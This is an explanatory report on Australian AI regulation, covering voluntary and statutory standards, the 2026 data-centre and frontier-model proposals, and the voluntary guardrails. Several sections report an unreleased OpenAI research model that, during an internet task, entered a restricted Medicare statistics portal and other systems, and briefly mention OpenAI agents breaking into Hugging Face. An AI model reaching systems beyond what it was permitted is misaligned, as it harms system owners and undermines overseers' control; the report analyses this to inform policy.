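# Australia's standards-based approach to safe AI deployment

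## What "standard" means in Australian AI policy

In Australian policy on artificial intelligence (AI), "standard" can mean a technical document from a standards body, advice from a government department, or a rule backed by penalties under an Act of Parliament. Australia has no general AI law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, regulation until mid-2026 rested mainly on voluntary guidance and older laws that apply to any technology. In July 2026, the federal government promised binding rules called "Australian Standards for AI". A business that assumes the word always means the same thing may treat advice as law or assume that a coming law is optional.

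| Instrument | Who writes it | Who must follow it | What happens on breach | Australian example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Nothing in itself; the usual legal consequences if a law or contract adopts it | AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on managing AI within an organisation |
| Government guidance | A department or agency | Nobody outside government | No penalty, though other laws still apply | Voluntary AI Safety Standard (2024) |
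| Statutory standard | Parliament, or a minister or agency using powers under an Act | Everyone the law covers | Penalties | Safety standards for hazardous consumer products |

### Three instruments under one name

A technical standard is a document, published by a standards body, that sets out agreed requirements or methods. It is voluntary unless adopted in a law or contract. Australia's main publisher of standards is Standards Australia, a non-profit organisation outside government whose technical committees bring together experts and interested groups. Standards Australia states in *Who We Are* that it does not regulate, enforce or certify.

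The leading AI example is AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, whose adoption Standards Australia (2024) announced on 16 February 2024. "AS" stands for Australian Standard, and "ISO/IEC" indicates that the text came from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, through which national bodies agree on common documents. The catalogue entry for Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes it as an identical adoption of the international text and lists it at about £106 before tax. The standard is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes for AI and does not set performance levels for products.

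A company can ignore this document without breaking the law. Safe Work Australia tells employers in *Model WHS Laws* that "Standards are not laws", and conforming becomes compulsory only where a law says so. That happens fairly often. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Do all products have to meet Australian standards*, counts roughly 7,519 Australian Standards and says federal, state or territory regulation refers to one third of them. A contract can have a similar effect between the parties who sign it. A company that falsely claims to meet a standard may also breach the ban on misleading conduct in the Australian Consumer Law, even if nothing obliged it to follow the standard.

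Government guidance is voluntary advice that a department issues, though its title may include the word "standard", as with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* (Chambers and Partners, 2024) dates its release to 5 September 2024, alongside a separate paper proposing mandatory rules for high-risk uses. The voluntary standard set out ten practices, which the government called guardrails. According to the industry group TCA, it drew on AS ISO/IEC 42001 and on a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was therefore advice whose content overlapped with a technical standard. Its October 2025 successor has a plainer title, Guidance for AI Adoption.

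Some documents for the public service are harder to classify. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which sets digital policy for federal agencies, has published an "AI technical standard" for government staff, but no standards body backs it. A separate government policy requires federal agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI, in the format set by the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* (2024). Agencies must follow this standard, but it places no obligation on private companies.

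A statutory standard is a rule made by or under an Act of Parliament and enforceable by penalties. Product safety standards are a familiar example. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the government sets minimum requirements for goods likely to be especially hazardous, such as rules on design, composition or packaging, and suppliers must meet them before selling the goods. A statutory standard may take its content from technical standards. The Department of Finance's *Best Practice Handbook on Standards and Conformance Policy* (2026) gives the example of bicycle helmets, where the mandatory standard recognises several existing standards and manufacturers can choose among them. The handbook advises policymakers to use mandatory standards only when the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and other tools would work less well, and to start from international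 standards where these exist.

The Australian Standards for AI would belong in this statutory group, if Parliament passes them. Their name is easily confused with "Australian Standard", the brand on Standards Australia's voluntary documents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page is also inconsistent, referring to the new "standard" in one sentence and "these standards" in the next. More seriously, their legal form is still undecided. Corrs Chambers Westgarth points out in *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* that the proposal's broad scope leaves significant questions about what kind of legislation would be used.

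Content can also move from one instrument to another. In March 2026 the federal government released expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure as guidance, which Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* treats as one of the foundations of the July announcement. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (2026) said that the new framework would incorporate these expectations and be "Clear, consistent and mandatory". A data centre operator could therefore be asked to do something under the guidance and later be required by law to do much the same thing.

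### The institutions

Standards Australia was founded in 1922, represents Australia in the IEC and was a founding member of ISO. The federal government has recognised it by agreement since 1988 as the country's peak non-government standards body. It can therefore influence the AI standards that ISO and IEC write and decide which ones to adopt.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has done most of the coordinating within government. For example, it consulted other agencies and assembled the Australian Government (2026) response to a Senate inquiry on AI. The National AI Centre, which wrote the 2025 guidance, promotes responsible adoption by business. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese set up the Office of AI in his department to coordinate the design of the Australian Standards for AI. He said the government had until then responded issue by issue and sector by sector.

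The Australian AI Safety Institute supplies technical expertise. Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the industry minister's joint release of November 2025, gave it the job of evaluating new AI capabilities and advising where laws might need updating. The institute has since begun testing frontier models (the most advanced available) with technical partners. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, says in *AI Safety Forum* that it works with regulators "without being a regulator itself". To fill that gap, the government announced plans in November 2026 for a separate AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work alongside the institute.

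### Principles, requirements and evidence

Any rule about AI has to specify whether it applies to developers, who build AI systems, deployers, who put them to use, or both. If a bank buys a language model and uses it to sort loan applications, the bank is the deployer and the company that trained the model is the developer. One organisation can be both. The distinction matters because the developer chooses the training and the built-in safeguards, while the deployer chooses the task, the staff who oversee the system and the people it affects. The mandatory rules that the government proposed in 2024 covered both groups in high-risk settings. Its safety proposals of November 2026 cover only "frontier AI companies", which EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes as developers of the most technologically advanced models.

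A rule also has to tell these organisations something definite. The earliest document in the Australian series, the AI Ethics Principles of 2019, did this only in outline. It lists eight aims:

- human, societal and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values
- fairness
- privacy protection and security
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision that significantly affects them
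- accountability

Anyone may adopt these eight principles, but doing so is voluntary. The similarly named Australian Privacy Principles, by contrast, are part of the Privacy Act and bind the organisations it covers. Few people would object to any of the eight, but two companies could both profess fairness and behave quite differently, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had fallen short.

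A requirement, unlike a principle, states what must be true of a system or an organisation in terms that someone can check. Under the principle of transparency, people should be able to understand when AI significantly affects them. The corresponding requirement is that federal agencies publish an AI transparency statement and keep it updated, and anyone can check online whether an agency has done so.

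AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system or its operator meets stated requirements, and communicating that evidence to others. The evidence may come from testing the system or examining how the organisation works. Charlton compared this to aviation, saying, "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification." An aircraft maker has to satisfy someone else that the design meets written requirements, and passengers rely on that judgement without seeing the test data. Assurance methods for capable AI systems are still under development. CSIRO, the national science agency, is studying how people can oversee and verify such systems at scale, with support from the AI Safety Institute and British partners, and Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

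### From ethics principles to promised legislation

The instruments generally became more forceful over time, though government policy changed direction along the way. The AI Ethics Principles came in 2019 and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024, when the government was also proposing mandatory guardrails. By 2025 it favoured lighter regulation, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The Guidance for AI Adoption followed in October 2025 with six recommended practices. The National AI Plan of December 2025 kept existing law as the foundation, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sets out in *Keep Australians safe*. On 15 July 2026, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian Standards for AI, whose main subjects include large data centres and the use of creative works in AI training. On 10 November 2026, after an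 OpenAI model had got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, the government added six proposed safety duties for frontier AI companies. A parliamentary committee then made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is yet law, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

As of 6 December 2026, no bill was known to have reached Parliament. The government was aiming for early 2027 for the standards it announced in July, and had given no date for the frontier duties. Other obligations were arriving separately. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies that a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). That duty applies whether or not an organisation follows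 any AI standard.

### The case for relying on standards

Ministers and standards bodies have given reasons for this approach in many places, usually one at a time. Put together, they make an argument with four premises, which the sections that follow test:

1. It is possible to write down what safe deployment takes, as requirements.
2. Someone can check whether a system or an organisation meets those requirements.
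3. Organisations will comply.
4. Standards keep pace with the technology better than statutes do.

The argument depends on all of them. For instance, a clear requirement gives the public little to rely on if nobody can verify compliance, and a good test does not help if the companies that matter decline to take it.

Standards Australia relies on the first premise when it calls standards "essential to the responsible uptake of AI". The reasoning is that committees have already turned a general wish for safety into specifications that manufacturers can follow for electrical wiring and building materials, and that they can do the same for AI. The AI specifications would have to cover a lot. One proposed frontier duty, to report incidents quickly, would need a deadline and a definition of an incident. For another, to manage serious risks from a model, the drafters would have to decide which risks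 count as serious and how much management is enough.

Albanese promised "a streamlined process for verifying compliance". Australia already verifies compliance in other fields through private firms that test products and certify organisations. The Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand assesses whether the certifiers are competent, and the National Association of Testing Authorities does the same for laboratories. Supporters of a standards-based approach expect similar arrangements to work for AI, with the AI Safety Institute also testing the most advanced models.

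The reasons to comply depend on the kind of standard. Voluntary documents appeal to businesses' self-interest. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, for example, tells businesses that being open about AI-generated content can lower their regulatory and reputational risks and give them a competitive advantage. Charlton argues more broadly that people will use AI more if they trust it, so safety helps the industry grow. The 2026 proposals would add compulsion. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that frontier companies would face financial penalties, in amounts the government has yet to specify.

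Speed is the reason ministers stress most. Albanese said the government did not want to legislate for every possible risk and spoke of "having the flexibility to keep pace with change". An Act changes only when Parliament amends it, whereas a department can revise its guidance on its own authority and a standards committee can issue a new edition. A government can combine legislation with this flexibility by putting a general duty in the Act and leaving the detail to a document that is easier to change. The November proposals seem to favour this approach, since another of the six duties would require frontier companies to comply with updated standards as the technology develops. How fast the binding rules could change would depend on who can update them and what consultation the Act requires first. The government has said only that more detail will follow further work.

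## The mandatory Australian Standards for AI proposed in 2026

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI, which proposed rules for large data centres and for the use of creative works in AI training, but no duties on the safety of AI models. The government proposed safety duties on 10 November, after a model belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A review of that incident made its own recommendations, and a parliamentary committee has since added more, so there are now four sets of proposals that are easy to confuse.

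| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Who would have new obligations | Position at 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Standards for AI | 15 July | Large data centres, and companies that train AI on Australian creative works | Consultation paper issued in September; bill planned for early 2027 |
| Rapid review of the Medicare incident | 10 November | Nobody yet | Government has accepted all 18 recommendations |
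| Six frontier duties | 10 November | Developers of the most advanced models | Bill planned for 2027, with no date |
| Parliamentary committee's report | November | Nobody, unless the government acts on it | More than 40 recommendations, none of them law |

### Data centres and creative works

In his July speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese said he was starting with infrastructure because AI needs land, energy and computing power, which lets a country with space and sunlight set conditions for companies that want to build there. He wanted to set them soon because the government could not renegotiate after companies had built whatever they liked. He was thinking of social media, which he wished the world had acted on a decade earlier.

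This argument is good for anything that has to be located in Australia. It is much weaker for model safety, because a developer can train a model in Texas and sell access to Australians over the internet without applying for an Australian building permit.

The rules on power are the most detailed. The next generation of large data centres would be legally required to underwrite new power supply (commit the money that gets it built) and to pay their full share of grid connection costs. They would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. Albanese also wants them to build renewable generation and "firming", the batteries and backup plants that supply power when sun and wind fall short. In the written release, Albanese and two other ministers added that data centres would have to cut their power use when the grid needed it.

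The promise to return as much energy as a data centre uses does not specify the accounting period. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its rated output would need a capacity of 400 megawatts to match that. The farm would return enough energy when measured over a full year, but not when measured hour by hour, because the data centre would still take all its power from other sources every night. Firming and the duty to cut demand would help, but how much depends on figures the government did not give in July.

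The water rules are looser. Data centres would have to minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need, but the ministers set no limit on use, and it is unclear how anyone would judge whether a centre had used as little as possible. Albanese said that Australia has enough room for data centres without their competing with new housing. He promised to work with the states and territories on suitable sites, with input from local communities.

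Albanese wants artists to control whether AI companies may train models on their books, music, art and journalism, and at what price. Scimex, a science news service, reported that he also ruled out any copyright waiver for AI firms. Artists' control may be hard to put into practice, because a company training a large language model copies the work of too many authors to bargain with each one. Much depends on whether authors could license their work collectively, and whether those who objected could still refuse.

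Training abroad is also difficult to regulate, because copyright law generally applies country by country and copying on an American server ordinarily falls under American law. To reach it, the government would probably have to make respect for artists' control a condition of selling or building in Australia.

Safety appears only once in the July release as a subject for the standards, in a list of "energy, water, safety and other requirements" for which the government would streamline compliance checks. In the speech, Albanese mentioned chatbots and children, a digital duty of care and AI in national security as matters other ministers were already working on. He announced no duty to test a model or to report an incident. The ministers left consumer safety to a later statement, and the Australian Government outlined a series of AI safety priorities separately that month.

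*Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, a report in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, nonetheless called the plan a "significant policy pivot". That seems fair, since the National AI Plan had kept existing law as the foundation only seven months earlier.

### From National Cabinet to the consultation paper

The federal government cannot easily do all this alone. Location, energy and water involve the overlapping powers of every level of government, as Albanese acknowledged, and he said he would seek agreement in August at National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state premiers and territory chief ministers. Whatever the leaders settled there, the details were still open in September. In *Getting it right* (2026), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked the public for views on a "proposed set of requirements". Large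 data centres would have to:

- make a positive contribution to the energy transition
- minimise water use through efficient and sustainable methods
- impose no net costs on consumers and communities
- engage meaningfully with local communities and councils
- contribute to skills and training

Some of these requirements would be much easier to check than others. An auditor can compare the cost of a grid connection with what the data centre paid for it. Showing that a centre imposes no net costs requires an estimate of what household bills would have been without it, and competent economists could disagree about that estimate. "Meaningful" engagement is even harder to verify. A company that held three public meetings and changed nothing could claim to have engaged, and the people who attended might disagree. The drafters could avoid some of these disputes by requiring particular steps, such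 as a minimum notice period and a published reply to each objection. Compliance would then be easier to check, although a company could take every step and still ignore the community.

The paper also proposes conditions for AI training, which include investing in local skills and research and supporting creative workers. PM&C wants AI investment on terms that suit Australia, but it also believes the country "cannot afford to forgo" that investment, for reasons of national security as well as productivity. These aims are in tension because a company that finds the terms too expensive can build elsewhere.

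In return, the government offers faster approvals. PM&C expects the standards to complement state and territory planning processes without duplicating them, so a builder would presumably still need state planning approval as well as meeting the national rules. That would save time only if the states stopped asking for the same information or accepted the national findings. The paper's approach to safety is much the same as in July. PM&C says AI training would benefit Australian security and safety, and leaves the protection of users to other measures, including privacy safeguards and the digital duty of care.

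### The Medicare portal incident

By the time PM&C was consulting on data centres, the government had learned of a different problem. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model had entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model, which OpenAI had not released to the public, was carrying out a research task on the internet when it engaged in what PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the later review call "mis-aligned activity", meaning roughly that it did things OpenAI did not intend.

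Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by the Guardian and Reuters, adds that the model reached three other systems in June and that OpenAI became aware of the incident in August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

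The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records. Albanese said no personal details had leaked and called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, though he regarded it as serious. The government was more critical of how OpenAI had handled the incident, and described its disclosure as "inadequate". OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to the parliamentary inquiry into AI.

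OpenAI was slow, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported on emails and texts that reveal delays in the Australian government too. A legal deadline for companies would not fix the government's delays. The government also needs a known address for urgent reports and someone whose job is to read them.

### What the rapid review recommended

PM&C led a rapid review of the incident, with help from several agencies that included the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, and the Australian AI Safety Institute. In the terms it published on 24 September, PM&C wanted recommendations on five subjects:

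- what people should report about AI incidents, at what threshold and through which channels
- which parts of government take charge, and how they share information
- what AI firms must tell the government, and how they cooperate during an incident
- whether existing offences and penalties are enough to deter such incidents
- how departments can protect their own systems

Services Australia, whose portal the model had entered, was among the reviewers. The government has released the 18 recommendations but withheld the findings, so outsiders cannot judge how critical the review was of the government's own performance.

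Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Recommendation 4 concerns ways to encourage timely reports, including of near misses. For example, the law could protect companies that disclose an incident, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what the government can do with information that organisations share about cyber incidents.

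Recommendation 8, on deterrence, asks the Attorney-General's Department to consult the federal police and others on two possible changes to criminal law. One is criminal penalties for "egregious" failures to comply with regulation. The other is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company if an AI model it developed behaved harmfully and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Under this offence, a prosecutor would probably not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the model to do what it did. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke seemed to have this in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

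The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable. He thinks fines have failed because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". A failure-to-prevent offence would meet his objection only if Parliament also made executives liable, since a convicted company would normally just pay another fine.

Encouraging disclosure and threatening prosecution can also work against each other. A company that reports a near miss gives the government evidence that its controls are weak. If prosecutors can use the report, the company has a reason not to file it, but if the report gives it complete immunity, a careless company could escape punishment by reporting first. One compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using the report itself but let them collect their own evidence.

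The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but Recommendations 3 and 8 are only to consider reforms, so it can still decide against those reforms. The published review creates no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, and sets no start date for any reporting rule.

### Six duties for frontier companies

The six duties came out on the same day as the recommendations and overlap with them on incident reporting. The duties are the firmer proposal. Albanese announced that legislation would set mandatory standards and create a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), although the Guardian reported that the six were obligations the government "would consider". The announcement came as unease about advanced AI was growing worldwide after a string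 of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

The law will need a sharper definition of a frontier AI company than the government has given so far. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is fairly easy to verify, but it goes out of date as developers learn to train more capable models with the same computing power. Scores on capability tests track the danger more closely, but companies and regulators could keep disagreeing about which tests to use. The regulator could also keep a list of named companies, which would at least make clear which companies the law covers.

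The duty on security controls would apply throughout development and deployment. Covering development matters because OpenAI had not released the model that entered the Medicare portal, so a law that took effect only when a company began selling a model would have missed it. Ministers have been less clear about what the controls should protect against. A company prevents theft of a model by limiting access to its files and encrypting them, but keeps the model out of other people's computers by restricting what it can reach on the internet and monitoring what it does there. Even excellent protection against theft would not necessarily have prevented the June incident.

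Companies would also have to identify and manage serious risks from their models, and White reports that this would involve risk assessments. An assessment does not by itself make anyone safer, since a company can accept the risk it finds. The announcement leaves open whether the regulator could intervene if a developer found a serious risk, failed to reduce it and wanted to release the model anyway. Ministers have spoken mainly of penalties, which usually come after a breach.

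Of the proposed duties, the Medicare case best tests incident notification. Companies would have to tell the government "rapidly", and the law will have to define that in hours or days and specify when the period starts. Under a 72-hour limit starting at the incident, OpenAI would have had to report by 21 June, long before it knew about the incident. If the period started when the company became aware, the deadline would have been 3 September at the latest, and OpenAI would have missed it by at least a week. Starting from awareness is fairer, but it favours companies that do not look very hard for incidents. OpenAI took more than six weeks to notice what its model had done, and such a deadline would not have shortened that delay. The law would also need to require companies to monitor models while they work.

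The law also has to define an incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites a case in which California officials said that a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. An Australian threshold based on damage might also exclude the Medicare incident, since the model apparently took no personal details. Recommendation 3 of the rapid review suggests a better test, which would make misaligned behaviour reportable in itself. That test would need limits, or companies would have to report every trivial case of a model ignoring an instruction. The government is also taking part in international work on common standards for reporting safety incidents, which could spare companies from applying a different definition in every country.

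The fourth duty is to allow independent evaluation of models, though the announcement sets no pass mark. It also leaves open who the evaluators would be and how much access they would get. The government could give the job to the AI Safety Institute or approve private firms to do it. An evaluator who can examine models before release and see the company's own test results learns much more than one who can only type questions into the public version. If the duty covered only released models, it would not have given evaluators access to the one that entered the Medicare portal.

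Companies would then have to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, in which developers typically explain which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Publication lets journalists, customers and the regulator compare what a company does with what it promised. However, a company that writes its own promises can make them easy to keep. The duty to publish would be much stronger if the law also set minimum contents and penalised companies for departing from their own frameworks. The government has yet to settle either point.

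The last duty would require companies to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. Bot Mutiny uses the word "responding", which is weaker than "complying", and a company's lawyers could exploit the difference. The announcement also does not identify who would write the updates. If the regulator writes them, frontier companies would answer to a public authority that can also punish them. If they are technical standards from ISO or Standards Australia, the companies' own experts may sit on the committees that write them.

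According to Reuters, the duties will be part of AI legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027, though the size of the penalties is still unknown. The government can also draw on the parliamentary committee's recommendations for that bill, but it doesn't have to follow them.

Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. Based on the wording announced so far, late notification looks like the clearest breach. A breach of the duty on security controls also seems likely, but would depend on which controls OpenAI had in place and what the law required. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

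### Who the proposals would cover

The obvious target of the November duties is an American developer that trains a leading model at home and sells access to it in Australia. Because it has paying customers there, it would be "operating" in Australia on almost any reading of the word. To collect a penalty, the regulator would want assets it could reach, such as a local subsidiary or Australian revenue, and it might need the power to restrict the service if the company refused to pay. A foreign laboratory with no Australian customers might not be "operating" in Australia, even if its experimental agent broke into an Australian website as OpenAI's did. A law that applied to harm done in Australia would cover the laboratory, but enforcement would depend on help from its home government.

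The July standards would affect the American developer mainly if it wanted Australian computing capacity. The rules on power and water would apply to it directly if it built a large data centre. If it rented space in someone else's, the law would have to specify whether the owner or the tenant was responsible for complying.

An Australian bank that buys this developer's model to sort loan applications would, as a deployer, have none of the six duties. The July standards would not affect it either, unless it ran a large data centre or trained AI on creative works. The bank might learn something from the developer's published framework, but the framework would describe the model's dangers in general and would be unlikely to show whether the model was turning down reliable borrowers in a particular suburb. Those borrowers would have to rely on existing privacy, discrimination and consumer protection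 laws. The mandatory guardrails that the government proposed in 2024 would have covered deployers in high-risk settings, and nothing in the 2026 proposals replaces them, which is a large gap in a policy that aims to make AI safe to deploy.

Finally, a firm with ten employees might download an open-weight model, whose trained files are published for anyone to use, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Whether the firm counts as a frontier developer depends on the test that Parliament chooses. Its own training run might cost a few thousand dollars, so a threshold based on the computing it used would leave it out. A threshold based on the finished model's capabilities might bring it in if it had started from one of the strongest models available. Leaving such firms out carries a risk, because fine-tuning can weaken the original developer's safeguards, and that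 developer may be abroad and unaware that the firm exists. But including them could require a tiny company to publish a safety framework and host independent evaluators.

The copyright proposal may affect this small firm more than the safety duties do. Albanese said that "no company" should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control, and he made no exception for small companies. If the firm fine-tuned its model on Australian news articles to make it write like a journalist, it would need permission from whoever controlled them. It might also want to know whether the original developer had permission for the works it used, but a small firm would have almost no way to find out.

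## The voluntary guardrails and the general AI law that was dropped

The 2026 proposals leave out most organisations that use AI, such as a bank sorting loan applications. The government does give these organisations detailed advice, and in September 2024 it proposed making nearly all of that advice compulsory for high-risk uses. It published two lists of ten guardrails on the same day, one voluntary and one for a future law, and nine of the ten were the same. The voluntary list remains in a rewritten form, but the government dropped the proposed mandatory one, and people still disagree about whether it should have.

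### Ten guardrails

The voluntary guardrails were the core of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the government wrote mainly for deployers. The table summarises the Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails* and shows where each one went when the government condensed them into six practices in October 2025.

| Guardrail | What an organisation should do | Main place in the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
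| 1. Accountability | Put a senior person in charge of AI, write a strategy for using it lawfully, and train staff | Practice 1 |
| 2. Risk management | Decide which risks it will accept, assess each system against them, and reassess when the system or its use changes | Practice 3 |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of data, and protect systems from attack | Practice 5 |
| 4. Testing | Set pass marks, test against them before deployment, and keep monitoring afterwards | Practice 5 |
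| 5. Human control | Give a competent person the authority and the means to intervene | Practice 6, with parts in 1 and 5 |
| 6. Informing people | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or produces content | Practice 4 |
| 7. Challenges | Give affected people a way to object and get an answer | Practice 2 |
| 8. Supply chain | Exchange information with suppliers and customers about how a system works and where it fails | Practice 4 |
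| 9. Records | Keep an inventory of AI systems, and enough documents for an outsider to check compliance | Practice 4 |
| 10. Stakeholders | Find out whom a system affects and what they need, and look for bias and barriers to access | Practice 2 |

Some guardrails are much more specific than others. Guardrail 6 lets organisations choose how they tell people about AI, while under guardrail 4 an organisation would set "specific, objective and verifiable" acceptance criteria, which are the results a system must achieve before anyone uses it. The organisation would link each criterion to a particular harm, set a threshold, and record why meeting that threshold is good enough. It would then test the system on data that resembles real use but was not used in training.

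Businesses had a reason to follow such detailed voluntary advice, because the government presented it as preparation for a law. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set "expectations for what future legislation may look like", and the government warned organisations under guardrail 9 that they might need their records for compulsory assessments.

### Six practices

The National AI Centre started work on a new version in late 2024. Most of the businesses it consulted wanted something simpler and easier to act on. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) has six practices:

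1. Decide who is accountable
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly
3. Measure and manage risks
4. Share essential information
5. Test and monitor
6. Maintain human control

The full version of the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* has 74 numbered clauses, compared with 116 in the old standard, though many of the new clauses have several parts. A short "foundations" version is for organisations that are new to AI or use it only in low-risk ways.

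The revision's useful additions include 11 clauses, out of 74, that apply only to developers. One covers testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Organisations should now report serious incidents, and ideally near misses, to regulators or the public within a reasonable time. They should also plan how to shut a system down, which the old standard barely covered. A long table lists existing laws that an AI system might break.

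The government says it kept all the old practices, but the guidance on testing is much less precise. Organisations should still define "clear acceptance criteria" that suit the system's use and risks, but they are no longer told to set a threshold for each harm, justify it in writing or test on unseen data. The old rule that a system's development team should not lead its audits has also gone, although riskier systems should still get an independent review of their testing. The nine boxes of advice for deployers on dealing with suppliers are gone, and only a few clauses on the subject remain, even though some of the people the centre consulted had asked for more help with buying AI.

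A business that built its procedures around the old standard may also struggle to convert them. The full version on the government's AI website, also titled *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), ends with a table that matches old clauses to new ones, some of which do not exist. For example, the table lists the advice on labelling AI-generated content under clauses 4.6.1 to 4.6.4, but practice 4 stops at 4.4. Presumably the table was based on an earlier draft.

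The shorter text is probably better for a café owner who wants to use a chatbot than for a company with a high-risk system, which needs the missing detail.

### A hiring tool under the six practices

Suppose a retailer receives 5,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that ranks them. The government counts this as a use that can do serious harm, because a biased tool could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone noticed. The retailer should therefore follow the full version of the guidance.

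Under practice 1, it would document who is accountable for the tool, perhaps the head of recruitment, and what authority that person has. It would also agree with the supplier on who monitors the tool, who fixes faults and who handles disputed results. Without this agreement, each could assume the other was checking for bias.

The record from practice 2 is an impact assessment. The retailer should talk to people the tool could affect and write down the possible benefits and harms for each group. A parent returning to work might score badly because of a gap in their CV, and so might someone whose disability had kept them out of earlier jobs. The retailer would also write a complaints procedure, but this may help less than it seems to, because someone who gets a standard rejection email can't tell whether the tool made a mistake. A lack of complaints would therefore not show that the tool was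 fair.

Under Practice 3, the retailer produces a risk assessment and a treatment plan. It estimates how likely and severe each harm is, compares the result with limits it set in advance, and decides what to do. For example, it might require a person to approve every rejection. It also has to consider the consequences of not using the tool, which is sensible because tired recruiters skimming 5,000 CVs can be biased too. The weakness is that the retailer sets its own limits, so if it is keen to cut hiring costs, it can accept a lot of risk to applicants and still follow the guidance.

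For practice 4, the retailer would add the tool to its AI register, recording its purpose, limitations, training data origins, test results and review dates. The register should also cover AI in software the retailer already owns, so the retailer might discover that its payroll system has been scoring applicants for years. The retailer would need the supplier's help with much of the register, but the supplier could withhold anything it considered commercially sensitive. The retailer would also tell applicants that software ranks them.

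Under practice 5, the retailer would keep a test report and a signed authorisation. It would ask the supplier for its test results and check that they are relevant, since a tool that worked well on American office staff may do worse on Australian shop assistants. It would then run its own tests, such as comparing how often the tool shortlists men and women. The accountable person would decide whether to deploy the tool and record the reasons. After that, the retailer would keep logs of its monitoring.

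The last records, under practice 6, are training records for the recruiters and a plan for when to switch the tool off and how to hire without it. The short version of the guidance suggests mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. How much this protects applicants depends on which applications the recruiters read. If they read only the 200 the tool ranks highest, they review everyone who gets a job but none of the 4,800 applicants ranked lower.

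The retailer ends up with a file that could help it catch problems early and defend itself in a discrimination case. However, it doesn't have to show the file to a regulator or a rejected applicant, or even keep one. In a 2025 survey that the government cites, only 29% of organisations had put relevant responsible AI practices in place.

### The proposal to make the guardrails mandatory

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) was a proposals paper for a law that would bind developers and deployers of high-risk AI. A system could count as high-risk because of its intended or foreseeable use. To decide, an organisation would consider the risk of harm to:

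- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, reputation or similarly important interests
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. A tool that decides whether applicants are suitable for a job would be high-risk. An automated roster that ignored employees' caring duties might be too, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not be.

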